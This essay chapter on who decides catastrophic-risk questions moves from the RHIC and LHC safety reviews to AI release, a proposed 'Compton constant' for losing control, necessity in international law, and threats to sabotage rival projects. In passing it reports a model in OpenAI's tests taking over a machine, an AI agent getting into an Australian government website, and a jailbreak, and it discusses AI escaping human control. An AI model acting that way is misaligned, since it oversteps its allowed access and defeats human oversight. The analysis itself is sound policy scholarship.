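In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, known as RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader asked *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, who later won the Nobel Prize in physics, replied in the July issue that it could not. He then mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms. In theory, a stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb one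 nucleus after another until it turned the whole earth into a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek called this implausible, but journalists seized on it.

Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished on 28 September. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate paper in August. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, so they had some stake in the outcome.

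Jaffe, Busza and colleagues give two kinds of argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The first is theoretical. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, survive in very small lumps, carry a negative charge and form in the kind of collision that RHIC produces. The four physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason why the last two might be true.

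Their second argument relies on cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking objects in space for billions of years. They calculated that iron nuclei had struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface at comparable or lower energies about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon has survived. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over its ten-year life. They used the same reasoning to dismiss the fear that a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy the universe. Cosmic rays had produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions, which puts the probability of RHIC causing such a change below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

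The argument works less well for strangelets. A strangelet made when a fast-moving cosmic ray hits the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), the CERN theorists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow-moving strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars observed, the theorists concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Their main limit on the risk was about 2 in 100 million over ten years.

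### Kent's objection and the physicists' answers

Both teams at first presented these limits as sufficient reassurance. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN theorists wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, showed that neither statement followed from the figures. A risk of 2 in a billion each year adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years, so the CERN limit does not rule out the earth's destruction in that time.

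Kent also converted the limits into expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone gives 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven report's most cautious limit, later revised to 1 in 100,000, gives 60,000. Nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. Because people are normally averse to large losses, Kent concluded that such a gamble is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same number of lives.

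The Moon argument was also less conclusive than it looked. The Brookhaven limits assume a rate at which the Moon would have met, on average, one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. At that rate it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. A limit with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

The Brookhaven physicists withdrew their claim about the comfortable margin. In their revised report, they gave limits for three sets of assumptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They also argued that the limits were never central, because established theory rules out the disaster, and that no limit can be set if one assumes arbitrarily bad physics. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd".

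De Rújula had a point if he meant that an upper limit is not an estimate. The true risk may well be zero, as Kent agrees. But if the limit is the only reassurance, a sensible person has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high, and Kent is right that the limits are too high to pass this test. The theoretical argument is much more persuasive, and it should have been the public case from the start, with an honest account of how sure the reviewers were. Kent says that the US government authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and that as far as he knows Brookhaven never went back to the government or the press with the revised one. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the first version.

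Kent also asked what limit would match existing safety rules. British guidelines on radioactive waste did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an event that might kill about five people. To be as strict about killing 6 billion, a regulator would need a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting everyone who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year. Kent concedes that such limits might block some research, and that his comparison leaves out the benefits. Some people at both laboratories had considered a looser rule, the asteroid test, which accepts any man-made risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. The CERN limit was about twice the asteroid risk. Kent finds the rule irrational, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more die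 of natural causes.

Kent's main complaint is about who set the safety standard. The laboratory's director picked the reviewers, who were not risk experts, and they decided what counted as safe. Kent wanted the public to agree on an acceptable limit beforehand and researchers with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, made a similar criticism. Johnson quotes him as saying that most of the colleagues he spoke to seemed more worried about public relations than about the facts.

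### The Large Hadron Collider in court

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the same fears at higher energies. By then, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined the theoretical assumptions on which Wilczek had ruled out black holes in 1999. Some of the newer theories suggested that the LHC might produce tiny black holes, though physicists expected them to evaporate at once.

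CERN asked five physicists, most of them its own staff, to update an earlier safety review. In June 2008, less than three months before the first beam, they reported that there was no danger. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, did the detailed work on black holes with Steven Giddings. Several theories independently predict that small black holes evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the earth would long ago have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to swallow the earth than it will naturally last, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. Physicists have published no odds of a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure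 of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a lecture.

Critics took CERN to court in several places, and Johnson followed the cases:

- A Swiss court dismissed a claim in 2008 because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland.
- A plaintiff in Germany tried to make the German government use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation. She lost, and the Federal Constitutional Court turned down her complaint in 2010.
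- The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in August 2008, in a short email that gave no reasons.
- In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, who had written the letter to *Scientific American*, argued with Luis Sancho that the US government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor held that American funding was too small a part of the project to give her jurisdiction.

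When Johnson wrote in late 2009, none of these courts had weighed the danger itself. Gillmor acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. Johnson remarks that if a worldwide regulator had set binding safety standards for accelerators, a judge could easily have stopped a machine that broke them. No such regulator existed, so opponents had to ask judges to halt an activity merely because it might be dangerous, which American courts seldom do.

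CERN did have a political forum, a council in which each member state has one vote. In 2008 it had 20 members, home to about 470 million people, or 7% of the world's population. That was a much better basis than Trinity's, but it left out the other 93% of the people at risk. Council members could also see only the physicists' side of the argument clearly, and the physicists had reasons to be defensive. The US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it, and one senior CERN physicist said that most member governments were desperate for a chance to close CERN.

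In August 2008 the CERN theorist John Ellis gave colleagues a talk on how to reassure the public, and mentioned a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. He said the best answer was to get the machine working, because within weeks everyone would know that the reviewers had been right. Johnson objects that a slow-growing black hole could sit inside the earth unnoticed for a long time, so an uneventful start would prove little. Starting the machine would also have ended the debate by making the decision irreversible. But an electrical fault damaged the collider, and collisions did not begin until November 2009.

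| Case | Who decided | How they judged the risk | Who reviewed it | Who knew beforehand | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Leaders of a secret US project | Energy gains against losses in hot air; Compton later claimed "three in a million" | The project's own physicists | Nobody outside the project | About three years |
| Starfish Prime, 1962 | President Kennedy | Forecast that added radiation would soon fade, which was wrong | Scientists advising the White House | The public | Months |
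| West Ford, 1961–63 | US government and military | Calculation that needles would fall from orbit, which was mostly right | American scientific panels | The public and foreign astronomers | About two years |
| RHIC, 1999 | Brookhaven's director, with US government approval | Theory, plus limits from cosmic rays | Four physicists chosen by the director, and three at CERN | The public, through the press | About ten weeks |
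| LHC, 2008 | CERN's council of 20 states | Theory, plus the survival of old stars | Five physicists, mostly from CERN, and its science committee | The public | Final report under three months before start |

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ is an extremely small number, but it is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for that. A safety report tells its readers how likely a catastrophe is if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is then

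P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. In a population of 8.2 billion, this raises expected deaths from about 8 to about 8,200. Nearly all the risk now comes from the second term, so reducing the first further would barely lower the total.

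Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Their best example comes from nuclear physics. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model ignored how one form of lithium would react. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were excellent physicists who knew the stakes, and their mistake, like the fear before Trinity, concerned fusion. The collider reviews had flaws too. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed.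 After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the second term of the formula must stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 has a flaw, the chance of disaster when there is a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim this without a substantial argument, and that CERN needed a further review by people from outside physics as well.

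The weak point in their case is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in the proof that a collider is safe is no reason to think it dangerous, and most such mistakes would make no difference. A sceptic can also ask whether the formula would forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky as dropping it. That answer is sound, but it means the formula is of little use without a plausible route to disaster, which black holes and strangelets only just provided.

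The formula is more useful as advice about reviews than as a source of numbers. A second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong. This is why the three layers of argument on black holes are convincing, as Ord and colleagues agree. They also recommend that outsiders repeat the calculations and that one team try to prove the experiment dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. Brookhaven did not deliberately do any of this, although the CERN paper served partly as an independent check.

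### When any one of ten can act

CERN built only one LHC. Several AI companies in at least two countries could soon be able to release equally dangerous models, and only one of them has to misjudge the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, that ten companies could each release one like it, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

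1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599 ≈ 40%

If 10 companies judge independently and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release is about two in five. With 14 companies, the chance is above half.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity. Someone who could act alone should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have chosen not to, and may need to defer to the group. If a release needed the support of at least two of the ten companies, the chance of a wrong one would fall to about 9%. If it needed the support of at least six, the chance would fall to about three in a million.

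The figures assume that each company's mistakes are independent. Companies that read the same research and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance of a wrong release towards 5% but also makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Competition could raise that chance, because a company that believes its rivals are about to release has a reason to conclude that its own model is safe. The curse also applies to blocking a model. If each of ten governments could block a good model, and each wrongly did so 5% of the time, the world would lose it 40% of the time. A country that shuts off a model for everyone, as the United States did in June, is acting alone just as much as a company that releases one.

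The principle of conformity is meant for people who are about to do something that others cannot undo. It gives a laboratory director a reason to hesitate, but it gives critics no reason to stay silent. It would be a bad rule if it kept critics quiet, since Kent and Calogero departed from the consensus among their colleagues and Kent got the Brookhaven report corrected.

### A Compton constant for AI

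Tegmark now wants AI companies to calculate risk as he believes Compton did. He and three of his students at MIT proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. His own estimate is 90%, as reported in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He says it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it", and hopes that several companies calculating the figure by an agreed method would create political pressure to make AI safer.

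The name is unfortunate, because Compton's number seems to have had no calculation behind it. Such a figure can persuade people that someone has measured a danger when nobody has. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) nevertheless defends rough figures. It argues that risk managers routinely work with contested estimates based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It adds that the worry about absurdly unlikely catastrophes does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but a high estimate can be as badly founded as a low one. An agreed method would at least let critics see and change the assumption that produced the 90%.

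The developers' own reports are closer to the Brookhaven review, since the organisation that plans to go ahead also judges the risk. OpenAI's report on Astra gave grades and pass rates but no probability of disaster. Even if it had included one, Ord's formula suggests that readers should have given that figure little weight. Suppose a developer put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there was a 10% chance that its argument was flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it was. The overall risk would then be about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but a 10% chance of a flaw isn't unreasonably high, given the UK AI Security Institute's conflicting results for Astra.

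In several ways the comparison with colliders makes AI look safer than it is. Collisions like those the physicists planned had already happened countless times in nature, but frontier models have no natural equivalent. The Brookhaven reviewers could also show that a disaster required four conditions to hold together, whereas a model can do harm in many separate ways. Some of these involve people who want to cause harm and, unlike strangelets, will adapt to whatever safeguards they meet. Model weights also can't be recalled once they are published, whereas a collider can be switched off.

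Other differences between AI and colliders favour AI. Most of the harm AI might do would fall well short of extinction, and smaller accidents come first. Ord and colleagues point out that a theory which also predicts minor disasters can be checked against how often they happen. Developers can do this with incidents such as the agent that got into an Australian government website, while a strangelet would give no warning. Patients might also die waiting if a model is held back, which is hardly true of a delay to RHIC. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year would therefore be the wrong standard for AI, and no developer could meet it.

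Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, thinks that the size of the risk is only part of the problem. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of their family. The driver at least asks, and the passenger says no, whereas AI developers have not asked. A 1% risk of killing everyone in the world would mean 82 million expected deaths. A defender of the developers could point out that some people, such as those with a fatal illness, might gladly accept the risk for the chance of a cure. That is a good reason to ask people, but it does not give developers the right to choose for them.

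Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because one refusal could stop even a harmless experiment. Kent's proposal is more workable because it only requires a public limit, set before the experiment by someone other than the people who want to run it. OpenAI did part of this by publishing its definition of a Critical model long before Astra, which is more than Brookhaven did for strangelets. But OpenAI wrote the definition itself, and when Astra met it, OpenAI also decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

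## Testing the claim that there is no time to ask

People who decide alone often say that the danger left no time to consult anyone, and sometimes they are right. In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. International lawyers have a test for telling such cases from abuses, and it is also useful for decisions about AI.

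### The plea of necessity

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, put the test into Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already accepted the Commission's test in 1997 as part of customary law, which binds all states. A state that breaks an international obligation can plead necessity only if its act

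- was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and
- did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

The plea also fails if the obligation itself rules it out, or if the state contributed to the emergency.

The 1997 case shows how strictly judges apply this. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams together on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and Budapest's drinking water, and pleaded necessity. The court rejected the plea.

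Washington would need this plea for its June order only if the order broke an obligation, such as a commitment in a trade agreement. But critics outside a courtroom can also reasonably ask whether the conditions are met.

A state must show objectively that the peril exists, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has done so. It may be unsure about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly shows the danger. The June order does badly on this test because Lutnick gave no reason and Anthropic said that rival models could do the same thing. A government that had blocked Astra on 1 September would have had a better case, since OpenAI's own tests had shown the model taking over a machine. The court also accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. A government that fears a rival's AI will be overwhelmingly powerful in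 three years can't show that.

An act isn't "the only way" if the state had a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and cooperation with other states counts as an alternative. Lutnick could at least have called allied governments. His letter had gone through no interagency review, so it is unclear whether anyone had compared the options. The plea also doesn't cover anything beyond what is strictly necessary, and the department's exemption for American operators two weeks later suggests that the first order was too broad.

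The interest that a state protects must also outweigh the interests it harms, and not only in its own opinion. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the breached obligation as one owed to a "less imperilled" state. This fits the *Torrey Canyon* case, because Liberia had little to lose from the bombing of a wreck, but it fits AI less well. A British hospital that lost its model in June faces the same hackers as an American one, and may have worse defences.

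The hardest condition for a state in the AI race to meet is that it must not have contributed to its emergency. Hungary asked its partner to slow work on the dams in 1983 and to speed it up in February 1989, three months before Hungary stopped work. The court held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation "by act or omission". The US government promotes American AI abroad and, according to Anthropic, helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If the government could have set conditions beforehand, it would be a weak defence to say that it merely let a private company build the model, because omissions count too.

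The rule is less harsh than it may seem, because a state that loses the plea over a past mistake can still act to protect people in danger. It must accept that it broke an obligation and compensate those it harmed, which seems fair for a country that has profited from the race. Even when the plea succeeds, the obligation applies again as soon as the peril ends, and the Commission left open whether the state should pay compensation.

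Countries without frontier companies have the strongest claim that there is no time to ask. If Australia had broken a trade agreement to shut out the kind of agent that read its government's files, nobody could fairly have accused it of starting the AI race.

Necessity never excuses aggression. The Commission's classic example of abusing the plea of necessity is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

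### Illegal but legitimate

Some people think a state may break the law for good moral reasons even when it has no legal excuse. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its repression of Kosovo's Albanians. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate", according to a summary republished by Balkan Witness. It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it beforehand, but the Commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression. The Commission put much of the blame on Russia, whose rigid commitment to a veto had forced NATO to act without a mandate.

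Many governments rejected this reasoning. Russia, India and Belarus drafted a resolution condemning the bombing, but the Council voted it down by twelve to three, and seven of the twelve were not NATO members. In 2000 the Group of 77, which speaks for most developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. The German lawyer Bruno Simma thought that only a thin red line separated NATO's action from legality, but he warned against turning the exception into a rule. Calling an intervention "illegal but legitimate" lets powerful states judge their own case, and other states can use the same argument. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo when he annexed Crimea in 2014, though he pointed mainly to its later declaration of independence.

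A government acting alone on AI can't easily cite Kosovo as a precedent, because NATO intervened there after months of failed talks, when people were already dying, while the June order followed neither failed talks nor deaths.

Allen Buchanan's 2001 article *From Nuremberg to Kosovo* makes a more general case for breaking the law. He argues that respect for the rule of law is a reason to obey, but a weaker one when the legal system tolerates grave injustice and offers no good lawful way to change. International law changes mainly when states consent, and many of those states do not represent their people. After the Second World War, the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg for starting a war, although it was doubtful that existing law made this a crime for individuals. On Buchanan's account, an illegal act needs more justification if the system is fairly just and legitimate or if the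 rule broken is one of its basic principles, and less if the act is likely to improve the system.

The worry is that only powerful states can break the law and get away with it. One test of their sincerity is whether they want others to follow the new rule. NATO failed this test, since Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told parliament that the decision to threaten Yugoslavia must not become a precedent. Washington would probably fail it too, because few American officials would accept Beijing cutting off every foreign user of a Chinese model overnight without giving a reason.

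### Making the decider answer before and after

A year after the invasion of Iraq, Buchanan and Keohane proposed a way to hold such states to account. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) concerns attacks meant to stop harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They think such an attack can be justified only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified wars without making it too hard to prevent disasters. Their scheme works as follows:

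1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of states.
2. Before acting, it presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body judge it afterwards.
3. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own rules for accountability before and after.
4. After the action, the impartial body checks the claims that each side made.
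5. It imposes sanctions on the states that acted or on those that opposed them, depending on what it finds.

The review makes a false alarm expensive without delaying the decision. Suppose a ban on a model costs foreign users $1 billion, and the government must repay them if reviewers find that it had no good evidence. A government that is 90% sure its evidence will hold up expects to pay $100 million. A government that invents an excuse and has a 10% chance of fooling the reviewers expects to pay $900 million. States that block action against a real danger also face sanctions.

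A decision to block an AI model is also easier to review than most decisions to go to war. If an attack prevents a disaster, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. But a developer can keep a copy of a blocked model, so reviewers could later try the June jailbreak and compare the results with those from rival models. They should judge the government by what it could reasonably have known at the time.

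The weakness is enforcement, because nobody can easily make the United States or China pay. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee also objected to the moral argument. Buchanan and Keohane replied that an appropriate institutional process could justify preventive force. That seems too optimistic, since a fair hearing doesn't make it right to bomb people who have done nothing. Their reply is more persuasive for an access ban, because foreigners can recover from one if reviewers overturn it.

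Buchanan and Keohane proposed a looser arrangement for drone strikes in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*. States would set out their decision procedures in advance and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards. An ombudsperson would investigate possible abuses and publish the findings. The arrangement would rely on publicity and domestic pressure instead of sanctions. It would suit AI better for now, because a government could join without giving anyone the power to punish it.

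### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In AI, the closest thing to preventive force is a 2025 proposal that states should be ready to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, made the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that one country might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. That country could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Either way, its rivals would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

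They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The pressure would increase in steps, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres, though they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They think states are already close to this position because AI projects are hard to protect. Since states only have to recognise the situation, the standoff needs no long treaty negotiations. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

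International law treats force and covert sabotage differently. In *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force unless the target consents, the Security Council authorises it, or they are defending themselves against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think a rival's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as such an attack. Most covert cyber sabotage would fall short of force, and no rule specifically forbids it, but it could still be unlawful if it coerced the other state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself.

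Striking a data centre, or threatening to, would therefore be illegal in nearly all cases. The Kosovo Commission found that NATO's threats of force likewise violated the Charter and that, in the end, only the use of force could keep them credible. Even in war, a data centre is a lawful target only if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after the strikes on Amazon's cloud sites, explains that this is hard to judge because the same building often serves civilians too.

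Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that seeking total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. They expect norms to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how governments will come to think, but a later change in the law would not make a strike lawful today.

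The critics also doubt that the strategy would work:

- Rehman and colleagues point out that stopping a project costs a country about as much as losing it to sabotage, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that smaller attacks would still signal alarm and force a rival to spend money on defences.
- David Abecassis worries that once AI systems do AI research without people, superintelligence might arrive within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years.
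- *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.
- *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side would need to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. It considers the standoff probably safer than an arms race but says a country could still build an AI system that escapes control.

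Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough odds on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives another 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

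0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are Delaney's guesses, but they show that someone can find each step likely and still think the whole argument will probably fail. He also separates whether this will happen from whether it should. Someone who thinks making superintelligence safe will require a long pause may accept some risk of war, while someone who fears nuclear winter more may not.

The proposal is a poor answer to the problem of legitimacy. It gives a say to the few states that can sabotage a data centre, but not to the other countries that would suffer from the war. It could also create the emergencies it is meant to prevent, because a state that fears its rival is about to finish has a reason to strike first without consulting anyone.

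A strike is also not the only option. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient so that the United States could deter conflict without an all-out race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. Neither strategy has a track record yet, but a state pleading necessity for a strike would have to explain why it had not tried either one.

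### "If we do not build it, they will"

Companies and governments often turn the fear of a rival into a reason to go faster. If we stop, they say, someone less careful will build the same thing, so stopping would make everyone less safe. The argument can be right, but only under conditions that its users seldom check. If r is the chance that our own project ends in disaster, q the chance that the rival builds if we don't, and s the chance that the rival's project ends in disaster, then building reduces the danger only if

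r < q × s

and if our project actually stops the rival's. Suppose r is 5% and s is 10%. If the rival is certain to build, we should too, because 5% is less than 10%. But if there is only a 40% chance that it will, holding back carries a 4% risk and is safer.

Suppose both countries reason this way, each sure that the other will build and is twice as careless, so both build. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% if each is right about its own risk and wrong about its rival's, and 1 − 0.9² = 19% if each is right about its rival's. If both had stopped, their projects would have posed no risk. Their certainty about q may also be self-fulfilling, since each keeps building partly because the other does.

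The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George who needs work and is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more zealous colleague will take it. Williams thought that even if George would do some good by accepting, it matters that he would be the one making the weapons. This point is fair about an individual but less convincing about a government responsible for millions of people. Still, it shows why "they would have done it anyway" is not a full answer to someone our own project has harmed.

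The argument that a rival leaves no time to ask can also persist after the rival has dropped out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

In AI, the race argument also serves people who want fewer rules at home. According to a Lawfare article, the head of a technology trade association called a ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". The article argues that the race has no finish line, so nobody can ever declare the emergency over. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing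 control of AI. A government that takes them seriously should treat its own role in the race as part of the danger it cites to justify acting fast.

### Which emergency powers last

If an international body made the decision, one country would not be deciding for everyone, but such bodies can also keep the powers they take in a crisis. In *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that international organisations use crises to stretch their authority and infringe rights, much as governments do. His article *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, summarises what happened to these powers afterwards.

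| Body and crisis | What it did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, after 11 September 2001 | Made permanent law for all states | It did so again, and the practice became normal |
| Security Council, after 11 September 2001 | Put terrorism suspects under sanctions with no legal remedy | It gradually accepted limits |
| World Health Organization (WHO), SARS | Took exceptional measures without clear authority | Member states made many of the new powers permanent |
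| WHO, swine flu | Declared a pandemic and took emergency measures | A backlash led to restrictions |

Power alone can't explain the difference between the Council's two cases, because the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks that the side that persuades others wins, and that the dispute is mostly about whether the power is still proportionate. Council lawmaking burdened only states, and fear of terrorism was still high when the Council made law again in 2004. The sanctions took basic legal rights away from named people, and the fear had faded by the time opposition peaked between 2006 and 2012. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the measures that applied the sanctions in Europe.

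He tests the theory on only six cases, and it is easy to say afterwards which arguments persuaded people. But his explanation is plausible, and if it holds for AI, a duty to report training runs will probably become permanent even if governments accept it only for one crisis. A power to cut people off from models would probably meet more resistance, since individuals would feel its effects. Fear of AI is also likely to last, which makes both measures more likely to stay.

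Emergency powers can also create what Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?*, call an "emergency trap". Once a body gains power by declaring an emergency, it has fewer obstacles to declaring the next one and more reason to do so. Their argument implies that limits on such powers should be written before the crisis, because whoever gains the powers will argue afterwards for keeping them. If a power expires on a fixed date, its supporters have to make their case again when people are less frightened.

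### Signs that an emergency is a pretext

Honest officials can be mistaken or too busy to explain themselves, so no single sign proves bad faith, but several together should make an outsider suspicious.

- The decider chose the deadline, as OpenAI did with Astra.
- The decider refuses a check that would fit in the time available. In March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, told the Security Council that his remaining work would take months, not years. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recalls that they found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. It predicted that gaining international support for another preventive war would be close to impossible, so a false alarm also makes it harder to raise a true one.
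- The measure doesn't match the danger, as when a government bans one company's models and leaves equally capable ones alone.
- The same emergency keeps justifying other things, such as the lobbyists' ban on state regulation.
- The measure has no end date, or survives the danger. Here the June order looks better, since the department lifted it after eighteen days.
- The decider won't let anyone judge the decision afterwards. This is the most telling sign, because a real emergency can excuse a government from asking beforehand, but it gives no reason to keep the evidence from independent reviewers once the danger has passed.

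## Choosing who takes part: small clubs or all states

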